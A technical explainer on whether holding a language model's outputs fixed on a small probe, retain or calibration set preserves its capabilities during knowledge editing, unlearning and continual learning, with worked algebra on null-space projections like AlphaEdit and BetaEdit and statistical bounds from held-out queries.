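# Does freezing a model's responses on a small probe set preserve its capabilities?

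## How a model's responses are held fixed on sample data

Developers often change a language model after its main training. They correct facts in it, train it for a new task, remove private or dangerous information, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Any of these changes can damage abilities the developers meant to leave alone. One common safeguard is to record the original model's responses to a sample of inputs, then change the model in a way that preserves those responses. Researchers call the sample reference data, a retain set or a calibration set, depending on the field; *probe set* is a neutral term for all three. The sample is tiny compared with the range of things people ask of a model, so the safeguard's usefulness depends on how well it also protects responses to inputs outside the sample.

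Knowledge editing rewrites single facts by adjusting a model's weights directly. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,000 new facts into each of three language models, 100 at a time. The largest model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their probe set was 100,000 statements from Wikipedia, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the latest Olympic Game", "was held in", "Paris". They recorded the internal signals these statements produced at each layer to be edited, then allowed only changes that left the layer's output on the sample almost unchanged.

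Fang and colleagues checked the edited Llama 3 on six general tests and report that its scores held even after 3,000 edits. They conclude that their method "protects the general capability learned from this knowledge's corpus". The tests involve judging the sentiment of a film review, deciding whether two sentences mean the same or one follows from the other, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and answering exam-style questions. Neither these tests nor the Wikipedia statements require the model to work through a calculation or write code, so the results leave open whether the edited model can still do either.

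The exam-style test is MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on factual and academic subjects. Two other benchmarks cover what the six tests leave out. GSM8K contains school math word problems, which a model normally solves by writing out several steps. HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and the grader runs the model's code to see whether it works. In principle, a model could keep its MMLU score and still score lower on the other two, since a multiple-choice question needs only one correct letter, while one mistake in a long calculation can make the final answer wrong.

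### Why a change for one purpose disturbs others

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it produces a probability for every possible next token. The model has many layers between its input and output. Each layer receives a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*, multiplies it by a large table of numbers, called the *weight matrix*, and passes the result on. The model uses the same matrices for history questions, arithmetic and Python code.

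Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps so that the model gives higher probability to the text its trainers want. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific collection of text. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) explains why its effects spread to other inputs. When a layer learns from an example, the change to its weight matrix is built from that example's activation. The change shifts the layer's output for any other activation in proportion to the overlap between the two activations (their dot product, which is zero when the vectors are at right angles). So training on a footballer's nationality changes the layer's output for every input whose activation overlaps with the footballer's. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

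Methods use probe sets in three ways: they make the model match its earlier outputs on the set, use its activations on the set to limit which weight changes are allowed, or continue training on the examples.

### Matching the original outputs

This approach started with image classifiers, in *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016). Li and Hoiem wanted to teach new categories to a network that already classified photographs, when the photographs for the old categories were no longer available. Before training, they ran each new photograph through the old network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old categories. They then trained the network on the same photographs to predict the correct new categories and to match the recorded probabilities for the old ones. The new task's photographs therefore also serve as the probe set.

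Li and Hoiem reasoned that if a network's outputs stay the same on all relevant images, its accuracy on the original task must too. But they warned that the new images "may provide a poor sampling of the original task domain".

For language models the same idea takes the form of a penalty on next-token probabilities. The version that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use for unlearning (training a model to lose specified information) is, in slightly simplified notation,

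$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)$$

Here $D$ is the probe set, $s$ is one text in it, and $s_{<i}$ is the part of the text before position $i$. The original model's probabilities for the next token are $p_{\theta_0}$, and the altered model's are $p_\theta$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the altered distribution is from the original. To compute it, multiply each possible token's original probability by the logarithm of the ratio between its original and new probability, then add up the results. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The trainer adds $R$ to the loss that produces the intended change. In unlearning, that loss is the sign-reversed training loss on the *forget set*, the examples whose content the model should forget.

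KL divergence weights each token by its probability under the original model, so changes to unlikely tokens add little to it. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of one in a thousand, and the altered model makes it a hundred times less likely, with the other probabilities rising evenly to fill the gap. The divergence at that position is then below 0.005. If the original model was certain of a token and the altered model halves its probability, the divergence is about 0.69. Li and Hoiem partly compensated for this by flattening both distributions before comparing them, which gives small probabilities more weight, though they found that the exact choice of measure made little difference to their results. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists a squared difference between log-probabilities as an alternative to KL.

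The table shows how well matching responses on new images protected the old task. It gives the drop in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points, after a network that had learned ImageNet's 1,000 object categories learned one further task. The drops are calculated from the accuracies that Li and Hoiem report for AlexNet, an early image network. Joint training, in the last column, used the old images and labels.

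| New task | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VOC) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

In the row for handwritten digits, joint training lost almost nothing, so weights that served both tasks existed and training could find them. Output matching did not find them, presumably because pictures of digits provide very little information about how the network tells dogs from lorries. Where the new images resembled the old ones, as with everyday objects, the loss was under one point.

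Judgments of the method's success have depended on the pairs of tasks chosen. Li and Hoiem discuss A-LTM, a nearly identical method whose developers worked independently and concluded that the original data must be kept. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks, since the A-LTM experiments went from small old datasets to large new ones. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) reports that Li and Hoiem's method outperformed newer algorithms when used with a better-suited architecture and standard image augmentations, such as cropped or flipped copies. According to Oren and Wolf, the prevailing view had been that the method forgets little over two tasks but fails over many. Some of the forgetting blamed on the method evidently came from the network it was used with.

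### Restricting the weight changes

A penalty discourages changes on the probe set without ruling them out. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces a stricter method, Adam-NSCL, which requires the weight change at every layer to give zero when multiplied by any activation from the earlier tasks. If this holds at every training step, the network's outputs on the earlier data provably stay the same. The permitted changes act only along directions in which the recorded activations have no component, called the *null space*. The method can discard the old data and keep one matrix per layer, the *covariance*, which records how strongly the activations point in each direction.

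In a real network, hardly any direction is completely unused. Wang and colleagues therefore allow updates along the least used ones, so the guarantee is only approximate. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) lists average accuracy losses on earlier tasks of 3.0, 3.7 and 7.2 points for Adam-NSCL on three series of image tasks. Small changes in responses to the recorded data and differences between test and recorded images can both contribute to these losses, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

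Saha and colleagues' Gradient Projection Memory instead uses a small random sample of each old task. It finds the directions that account for nearly all of the sample's activation strength (at least 95 per cent in their experiments) and removes the part of every later training step that lies along them. On two of their series of image tasks, average accuracy on the old tasks' test images fell by less than half a point, although the method had sampled only 100 or 125 training images per task. The method thus worked well on inputs outside the sample, but the setting was easy because test and training images came from the same collections and every task had its own output layer, which later training left unchanged. In a series of scrambled-digit tasks that shared an output layer, accuracy fell by about three points.

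This kind of protection leaves the network less capacity to learn new tasks. After training on five unrelated datasets, 78 per cent of the directions in Saha and colleagues' network were closed to further updates, and they note that the network can learn nothing more once the memory is full. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library with a comparison of such methods, reports the same limitation for both Adam-NSCL and Gradient Projection Memory.

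AlphaEdit, the method in the opening case, takes its projection from Wang and colleagues and applies it to a few layers of a language model. Knowledge-editing methods treat the matrix they edit as a lookup table. The input activation, called the *key*, encodes a subject and a relation, and the output encodes the object. Keys from the Wikipedia statements define the directions that the edit should leave unchanged.

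In *Fora*, a newer variant, Zhou and Xie (2026) argue for protecting the activation directions that a particular ability, such as translation, uses, rather than proxies such as parameter distances, output matching and the structure of the weights. They estimate these directions from unlabelled inputs that exercise the ability, and prevent the main part of the weight change from acting on them. A second, much smaller part may still act on them, so Fora permits a limited adjustment, whereas Adam-NSCL aims for none.

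Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a widely used unlearning method, uses only a penalty to hold activations in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it as pushing activations on the forget set towards a random vector while penalising movement of the activations on a retain set. The outcome depends on the balance between the two. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports a search over RMU's settings on Llama 3 in which most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed it.

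### Training on examples to be retained

The simplest way to use a probe set is to keep training on it. One such method, which Maini and colleagues call Gradient Difference, raises the training loss on the forget set and lowers it on examples that the model should retain. The altered model must still give high probability to the *correct text* of these examples.

Training on retained text constrains the model less than output matching does. A KL penalty discourages changes to the original model's full distribution, including its second and third choices, its uncertainty and its mistakes. A loss on retained text depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. The rest of the distribution may shift freely, and the model may even improve on the probe set, so "holding responses fixed" is only a loose description of these methods. In practice, the same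 retained examples are often used for both losses. *TOFU* compares the two on the same data, and *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes its KL method as Gradient Difference with the retain loss replaced by a penalty on departures from the original distributions.

### What goes into a probe set

Everything a model should retain is far too large a set to use. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) observe in *CURaTE* that unlearning methods typically use a small subset instead, usually counterexamples to the forget set. The sizes and sources of these subsets vary widely across the literature, as do the claims.

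| Source | Probe set | Claim about what survives |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hoiem | training images of the new task, between 5,360 and 5,994 for the three main ones | the network's "original capabilities" |
| Wang and colleagues | all training data of the earlier tasks, in summary form | outputs on those data, if the condition holds exactly |
| Saha and colleagues | 100 to 300 training images per earlier task | past tasks, with "minimum to no interference" |
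| Fang and colleagues | 100,000 Wikipedia statements | stored knowledge and general capability |
| Zhou and Xie | unlabelled inputs for one chosen ability | that ability, for instance translation or school mathematics |
| Maini and colleagues | one random question-and-answer pair for each pair to forget | little; they present the methods as weak baselines |
| *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, on RMU | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, over 250 training batches | overall ability, with a minimal fall in MMLU |

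The *TOFU* row doesn't show how small a probe set can get. The benchmark contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions each, and its smallest task is to forget two of them. One pass over the forget set then uses 40 retained examples, and the standard five passes use at most 200 of the 3,960 available. These examples all concern other invented authors, so the probe set covers nothing the model learned before it was trained on this benchmark. Maini and colleagues do test for damage to that earlier knowledge, with questions on real authors and world facts.

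There is no agreed method for choosing the sample. Maini and colleagues suspect that text close in meaning to the forget set makes a good retain set, because related knowledge is the most entangled with what has to be removed. They expect suitable data to be hard to find outside a benchmark that supplies it. RMU's original implementation used general encyclopaedic text instead. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, replaced that text with examples from the task's own retain set and reports that RMU still worked. When the number of examples is fixed, using text close to the forget set protects the knowledge most likely to be damaged, but covers fewer topics than a general sample, which has fewer examples of each.

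Bae and colleagues reject the whole approach because they believe any change to a model's weights inevitably causes forgetting. Their system leaves the model unchanged and refuses prompts that resemble any in a stored list of forget requests. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since Saha and colleagues measured near-zero losses, although they tested small image classifiers on a few tasks.

### Four questions about reach

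The phrase "preserves the model's capabilities" can mean at least four different things, and they call for different evidence.

1. Are the probes themselves held fixed? An exact constraint would leave a layer's output on them unchanged. Approximate null spaces and finite penalties allow some change, known as *leakage*. Anyone with both models and the probe set can measure it.

2. Are fresh inputs of the same kind held fixed? In the opening case these would be Wikipedia facts outside the 100,000. The test requires a *held-out set*, meaning inputs that played no part in changing the model. Saha and colleagues' test images are an example.

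3. Are inputs of other kinds held fixed? Arithmetic and code belong here when the probes are encyclopaedic statements, and so does ImageNet when the probes are handwritten digits. Unintended change on such inputs is *spillover*. No sample of Wikipedia facts, however large, measures it directly.

4. Are *latent capabilities* held fixed? These are abilities that show only under repeated sampling, better prompting or brief retraining. A model may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, so that an ordinary test with one attempt per problem records a failure both before and after the alteration, whether or not the ability has survived. Such rare successes often run through tokens of low probability, where a KL penalty on the probe set has little force.

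## What the algebra guarantees, and for which inputs

Of the methods described so far, only those that restrict weight changes come with a proof that responses on the probe set stay the same. The proof is a few lines of linear algebra, and its conditions show which other inputs it covers. AlphaEdit is the simplest case because it computes each edit from a formula instead of through many training steps.

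### The proof for one layer

In each layer it edits, AlphaEdit changes the second matrix of the feed-forward block, $W$. The $n$ sampled keys are the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and the layer's original outputs on the sample are $V_0=WK_0$. Adding a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ changes the output for a key $k$ by $\Delta k$, so the outputs on the sample stay the same exactly when $\Delta K_0=0$.

Fang and colleagues meet this condition with a projector, a matrix $P$ that removes from any vector the part lying along directions the sample uses. They start from the covariance of the keys, $C_0=\frac{1}{n}K_0K_0^\top$ (the factor $\frac{1}{n}$ makes no difference to the null space). Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared strength of the sampled keys along one of them. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero become the columns of a matrix $U$, and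 $P=UU^\top$. A mean of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so no sampled key has any component along the columns of $U$. Hence $PK_0=0$, and

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0+\Delta(PK_0)=WK_0=V_0.$$

The guarantee holds for every $\Delta$, so the editor can choose $\Delta$ purely to fit the new facts. It also holds after any number of edits, since each one adds another term that vanishes on $K_0$. The output for an unsampled key is also unchanged if that key is a weighted sum of sampled keys.

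The proof applies only to the matrix that the editor finally adds to $W$. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, simulated ten institutions that each computed 500 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL and then pooled them. Simple averaging would have kept the guarantee, but they used an existing merging rule that multiplies each institution's update on the right by a matrix of weights, which can give the update components in the protected directions. Each institution's update satisfied the constraint almost perfectly, but about 14 per cent of the merged update, by norm, lay outside the null space. Accuracy on facts close to the edited ones was 4.2 points lower than when a single editor made all 5,000 edits.

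### A penalty and a projection compared

AlphaEdit modifies an earlier method called MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced. MEMIT doesn't forbid changes on the sample. It weighs them against errors on the new facts. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts, and $V_1$ the outputs that would make the model state them. MEMIT minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0\Delta^\top).$$

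The second term is $\lambda$ times the mean squared change in the layer's output over the sample. Writing $R=V_1-WK_1$ for the error before the edit, the solution is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{MEMIT}}=RK_1^\top(\lambda C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the developers set $\lambda$ to 15,000 and took the covariance from 100,000 samples of WikiText. AlphaEdit drops the penalty on the sample, relies on $P$ instead, and adds a penalty on the size of the update. For a first batch of edits this gives

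$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AlphaEdit}}=RK_1^\top P(K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}.$$

For later batches, a further term in the brackets penalises changes to the outputs for facts written earlier.

With a single new fact, both formulas become simple enough to compare. Let the fact have key $k_1$ and error $r$. The output for any other key $k$ then changes by

$$r\,\frac{k_1^\top C_0^{-1}k}{\lambda+k_1^\top C_0^{-1}k_1}\ \text{ under MEMIT},\qquad r\,\frac{k_1^\top Pk}{1+k_1^\top Pk_1}\ \text{ under AlphaEdit}.$$

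Both changes are proportional to an overlap between $k$ and $k_1$. AlphaEdit counts only the overlap along directions absent from the sample. MEMIT counts every direction but divides each one's contribution by its strength in the sample, so the directions weakest in the sample get the most weight. The two methods are therefore more similar than the terms "soft" and "hard" constraints suggest.

### Keys outside the sample

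For a key that nobody sampled, AlphaEdit changes the output by $\Delta Pk$. The part of $k$ along directions the sample uses drops out, and the rest passes through to the output. Over a whole body of text whose keys have covariance $\Sigma$, the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta Pk\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta P\,kk^\top P\Delta^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta P\,\Sigma\,P\Delta^\top).$$

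The projector $P$ is computed from the sample, but $\Sigma$ changes with the text the model is reading. The proof does not bound how large $\Sigma$ can be on other text along the directions that $P$ leaves open.

An update that barely changes a layer's output on the sample can change it much more on other text. Suppose a made-up layer has three-number keys and a single output, and the sampled keys have covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5,\,0.01)$. An editor who treats any direction with an entry below 0.02 as unused may write along the third. Let the update be $(0,0,2)$, so that the output changes by twice the third number in the key. The mean squared change on the sample is $2^2\times0.01=0.04$. On another kind of text, with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(0.2,\,0.2,\,1)$, the keys are about as strong overall (the entries sum to 1.4, against 1.51), but the mean squared change is $2^2\times1=4$,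 a hundred times larger.

An equally large update along the first direction, $(2,0,0)$, would have changed the sample's outputs by 4 on the same measure and the other text's by only 0.8. In this example, protecting the sample increases the damage elsewhere. The penalty method would have a similar effect. For a new fact with the key $(1,1,1)$, MEMIT's update is proportional to $C_0^{-1}k_1=(1,2,100)$, which lies almost entirely along the third direction.

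Both methods therefore put new information in directions that are rare in the sample. This is harmless if those directions are rare in everything the model does, but it may be very harmful if the sample consists of encyclopaedia articles and the directions matter for Python. The algebra doesn't determine which case applies to a real model, because that depends on how much the directions the model uses differ between kinds of text.

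Collecting more text from the same source doesn't remove the problem, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of the same covariance. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu et al., 2025) reports that MEMIT usually uses about 44 million keys per layer, but that about 32,000 gave nearly identical editing scores on GPT-J. Those scores cover the new facts, paraphrases of them and neighbouring facts. The paper does not test how the number of keys affects performance on other tasks. Once a sample is large enough to estimate the covariance, the choice of text probably matters more than the amount.

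### Why the probes themselves drift

The proof needs directions that the sample doesn't use at all, and AlphaEdit, like Adam-NSCL, has a shortage of them. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 numbers. Gupta and colleagues explain that a covariance matrix of that width is invertible once the sample contains 16,384 linearly independent keys, so it has no zero eigenvalues. A sample of millions of keys uses every direction at least a little. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) states that the covariance typically has full rank, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AlphaEdit.

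Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero, and Liu and colleagues use 0.02. This makes $PK_0$ small instead of zero, so every edit slightly changes the outputs on the sample. If $\tau$ is the threshold on the eigenvalues of the covariance, the mean squared change on the sample is at most $\tau\|\Delta P\|^2$, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This limit rises with the size of the update, and the total update can grow very large over a long series of edits.

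Liu and colleagues measured this leakage on Llama 3 as the norm of $(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0$ after up to 2,000 edits applied one at a time. The edits came from CounterFact, a standard collection of false statements for a model to adopt. AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero from the start, kept growing, and was often larger than MEMIT's. The comparison with MEMIT is less surprising given that, for a single edit, MEMIT's formula by definition gives the smallest mean squared change on the sample among all updates that fit the new fact equally well. AlphaEdit could match that only if it had an exact null space to work in.

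Later edits can also overwrite facts written earlier in the series. AlphaEdit computes $P$ once, from the original sample, and writes every new fact along the directions that $P$ leaves open. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that, in tests of up to 10,000 edits, the keys of previously edited facts overlap more and more with those directions as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit's extra term for earlier edits discourages overwriting them but doesn't prevent it.

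Liu and colleagues prove that this term, which penalises changes to earlier edits, also keeps the total weight change smaller, provided the edits don't pull in opposite directions. They also tried shrinking the updates in other ways, such as doubling MEMIT's $\lambda$ or replacing the keys of earlier edits with random ones. These reduced the total change somewhat, but the model learned the new facts less well.

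Their own method, BetaEdit, puts MEMIT's penalty back inside AlphaEdit's projection, so that changes in directions below the threshold are penalized too. Every 1,000 edits, it also adds the keys of all earlier edits to the covariance and recomputes the projector. The table shows the percentage of new facts that Llama 3 gave as its top answer after long series of single edits. ZsRE is a second collection of facts, written as questions. All three methods included the penalty for earlier edits.

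| Method | CounterFact, 5,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 5,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1 | 0 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 73.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

A zero here means the model had broken down completely. The result doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, whose model kept its scores after 3,000 edits, because they wrote 100 facts at a time and so made only 30 separate updates. Both parts of the remedy were necessary on CounterFact, where Llama 3 collapsed by 5,000 edits if either part was missing.

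BetaEdit preserved some of Llama 3's capabilities better than others over 10,000 edits. On CounterFact, the model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 60.1 after the first 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000. But the share of unrelated test facts that it got right fell by more than half over the full series, from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent. On ZsRE, that share rose from 37.2 to 43.9 per cent. BetaEdit also depends on attaching each edit to the last token of the fact's subject. When Liu and colleagues instead used the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys of different edits overlapped heavily. Llama 3 then retained only 54.7 per cent of the new facts after 300 edits, and broke down by 2,000.

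If the projection leaks this much, it may not be what protects an edited model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, inspected AlphaEdit's projector on Llama 3 and found that only a few dozen directions exceed the default threshold. The projector removes those and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. When they switched it off, success on new facts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts stayed almost the same over most of the range of settings they tried. Changing the weight of the penalty on update size changed all three substantially. A lower threshold, which removes more directions, protected neighbouring facts better but sharply reduced success on new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the removed directions also carry information the edit needs.

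This is good evidence that the size penalty is mainly responsible for AlphaEdit's editing scores in its default form. The comparison with and without the projector did not test mathematics, code or other general abilities, so the projector may still give those some protection. Yang and colleagues propose a penalty on individual weights, scaled by how sensitive the model's predictions are to each.

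### From one layer to the whole model

The proof concerns the output of one matrix, but a user sees next-token probabilities. These depend on every layer and on every earlier token, because attention lets each position draw on those before it. If an edit to one layer leaves that layer's output unchanged at every token position in a text, everything downstream receives the same input as before, and the model's final probabilities are identical. If the output changes at even one position, attention can carry the change to all later positions.

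To hold a whole text fixed, a sample therefore needs the key of every token in that text. Fang and colleagues describe $K_0$ as encoding 100,000 pairs of subject and relation, which would give one key per statement. Gupta and colleagues count 44 million keys for MEMIT, which come from every token in the sampled articles. With only one key per statement, the other tokens are unprotected even in the probe statements.

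Long answers raise the same difficulty because each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next. If the probe set contains a school mathematics question without its solution, it fixes the probabilities for only the first token of the answer, and the keys of the later steps may lie in directions that no probe uses.

Editing several layers adds another condition. Liu and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, as is usual for AlphaEdit. If the constraint held exactly in layer 4, the probe texts would arrive at layer 5 with the same keys as before, the constraint there would apply to the right vectors, and so on up to layer 8. With leakage in layer 4, a probe's key at layer 5 shifts from $k$ to some $k'$. The output of layer 5 then changes by

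$$(W+\Delta)k'-Wk=W(k'-k)+\Delta k+\Delta(k'-k).$$

The proof includes only $\Delta k$, which the projector keeps small. The term $W(k'-k)$ is the earlier shift multiplied by the old weights, and $\Delta(k'-k)$ is the new update applied to a shift that the recorded keys don't include. Sugawara and Okada describe the same problem for pooled edits, where changes to lower layers alter the keys in higher layers, so the edits' statistics no longer match them.

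For a text outside the sample, the shift begins at the first edited layer, whether or not the constraint is exact. The formula for $\Delta Pk$ gives the direct change at that layer. The effect on the final answer may differ, because later layers can cancel the change, be insensitive to it, or amplify it enough to alter the chosen token.

### Units that are silent on the sample

AlphaEdit edits a matrix whose outputs go straight into the rest of the network, so linear algebra completely describes the layer's change. Fine-tuning usually also changes matrices whose outputs first pass through a nonlinear function. In many older language models this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of the matrix and its ReLU form a *unit* that is either active or silent on a given token.

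Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, work out exactly how the output of such a layer changes. Let $z$ be a unit's value before ReLU with the old weights, and $\hat z$ its value with the new weights. Summed over any set of tokens, the squared change in the unit's output is

$$\sum_{\text{stays active}}(\hat z-z)^2+\sum_{\text{falls silent}}z^2+\sum_{\text{switches on}}\hat z^2.$$

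A token adds nothing to the sum if the unit stays inactive on it. If $z$ goes from 1.5 to 0.5, the token adds 1. If $z$ goes from 0.4 to −0.2, it adds 0.16, and if $z$ goes from −0.4 to 0.3, it adds 0.09. If $z$ goes from −0.4 to −3, it adds nothing, even though this is the largest of the four changes in $z$.

The formula shows that the projections in Adam-NSCL and Gradient Projection Memory are stricter than necessary for such layers. Both methods block weight updates along the same set of directions in every row of the matrix, to protect every unit on all the sampled text. But in OPT-1.3b, a ReLU model with 1.3 billion parameters, the unit is inactive on the token in 96 per cent of token-unit pairs, and half of the units are active on at most 11 of 2,048 sampled tokens. Protecting one unit in that half exactly requires blocking at most 11 directions in its own row, whereas a shared set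 has to cover the active tokens of all units.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a projector for each unit. After every training step, it restores the unit's original values on up to a fixed number of the sampled tokens where the unit was active. Tokens where the unit was inactive impose no constraint, so the unit can switch on for them. In OPT-1.3b, 19.5 per cent of units were active on none of the 2,048 tokens, so their rows are free to change. Some of these units may well be active on kinds of text that the sample lacks, and nothing protects their values there. They correspond to the third direction in the made-up layer above.

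To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned these matrices in OPT-1.3b on 65,536 tokens of Wikipedia text. The probe set was 2,048 tokens from MiniPile, a varied collection resembling OPT's original training data. They measured loss (the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better) on 1,024 other MiniPile tokens, and accuracy on five tests that include predicting the last word of a passage, common-sense completion and school science questions. The table gives averages over three runs. "Directions" is the average number of directions closed per row, out of 2,049.

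| Method | Directions | Rise in loss on held-out text | Fall in mean test accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0.268 | 2.94 |
| Adam-NSCL | 34 | 0.046 | 1.08 |
| Adam-NSCL, more directions | 259 | 0.023 | 0.85 |
| Projector per unit | 34 | 0.024 | 1.02 |

On held-out text from the same collection, all the projections worked well. The per-unit version lost about half as much as Adam-NSCL with the same number of directions, and it did better in 24 of 27 paired runs across six such comparisons. On the larger OPT-6.7b, forgetting was equally low with both methods, but the model learned slightly more of the new text with the per-unit version. A control run confirmed that the choice of directions matters, since the loss still rose by 0.232 after closing about 259 random directions per row.

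These results bear on the dispute about AlphaEdit. Closing 34 of 2,049 directions barely alters a typical vector, but it removed 83 per cent of the forgetting. A projector can therefore be close to the identity matrix and still prevent a great deal of forgetting, presumably because most of the activations' strength lies in a few directions. Yang and colleagues' stronger evidence is the direct comparison of AlphaEdit with and without its projector. The projector may add little because AlphaEdit already limits the size of each update by other means.

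Zhang and colleagues also varied which tokens the constraint protected for each unit, keeping the number the same. Choosing at random among a unit's active tokens worked as well as choosing those on which it was most active. Protecting tokens drawn at random from the whole sample left more than twice as much forgetting, and protecting those on which the unit was most deeply silent left almost four times as much.

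The constraints also reduced switching on in text not used to build the projector. On the held-out MiniPile tokens, the "switches on" part of the formula totaled 9,239 without a constraint, 1,785 with a per-unit projector and 1,622 with a shared projector of about the same size. This is probably because constrained training moves the weights less in the directions that ordinary text uses. No theorem guarantees this reduction for new text, and the per-unit method doesn't constrain silent tokens even in the sample.

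Protection was weaker on the five tests than on the held-out text. The per-unit projector with 34 directions prevented 91 per cent of the rise in loss on the text but only 65 per cent of the fall in accuracy on the tests. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because loss and accuracy are on different scales and there were just three runs. The projector's advantage over Adam-NSCL was a factor of two in the loss but 0.06 points in accuracy. Llama 3 and most other recent models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their units are never exactly silent and the three-part formula does not apply to them as it stands.

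## What agreement on a sample implies about other inputs

Linear algebra covers only inputs whose activations lie in the span of the sample's activations. For other inputs, a developer can use statistics, which assumes nothing about the model and depends only on how the test questions were drawn. Theories of training go further by using the fact that all inputs pass through the same weights. They can support either answer to whether freezing preserves capabilities, because changing shared weights can damage responses outside the sample, but holding the sample's responses fixed can also protect them.

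### What unchanged answers establish

Let $p$ be the share of all queries on which an alteration changes the model's answer, under whatever definition of "change" the developer prefers. If the developer draws $n$ fresh queries at random, the chance that none of them shows a change is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives $n\ln(1-p)\approx-3$, and since $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$ for small $p$,

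$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of the answers to a hundred probes change, the upper bound on the rate of change is therefore about 3 per cent. With a thousand probes, it is about 0.3 per cent. If one of the hundred answers changes, the bound rises to about 4.7 per cent.

The bound applies only to queries drawn in the same way as the sample, so a test on Wikipedia questions gives no bound for questions about Python. It is also an average, and the changes may be concentrated in one kind of query. If 2 per cent of a service's queries ask for code, a random sample of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of containing no code queries. Finding all 100 answers unchanged therefore does not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that every answer about code has changed.

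The calculation also assumes that the developer finished changing the model before drawing the probes. If the method used the probes, it will reproduce the original answers on them whatever $p$ is. A lookup table that stores the original answers to 100 queries and returns nonsense for everything else would pass the test with $p$ close to 1. An exact null-space constraint is far less crude, but it also guarantees agreement on the probes, so that agreement is no evidence about other inputs. AlphaEdit's 100,000 Wikipedia statements would give a bound of 0.003 per cent if they were a fresh sample, but they give no bound because the method computed its projector from them.

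A held-out set restores the 3 per cent bound. The developer can draw 200 queries, give 100 to the method, and keep the rest aside until the model is final. If none of the held-out answers has changed, the bound holds, however closely the method fitted the other 100. It stops holding if the developer uses the held-out answers to choose between versions. Suppose someone tries 20 settings, each of which changes 3 per cent of answers across all queries. Each setting has a 4.8 per cent chance of showing no change on 100 held-out queries, so if the settings fail independently, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one shows no change. Versions of the same method tend to fail on the same queries, so the true figure is lower.

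### Rare skills

Random samples consist mostly of common queries. If a skill is needed in one of 10,000 queries, the probability that 100 random probes all miss it is $0.9999^{100}$, or about 99 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of including it at least once requires $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.9999$ probes, which is about 30,000. A single example can show only whether one answer changed. Collecting 100 examples, enough for a 3 per cent bound on how often answers requiring that skill changed, would take about a million random queries.

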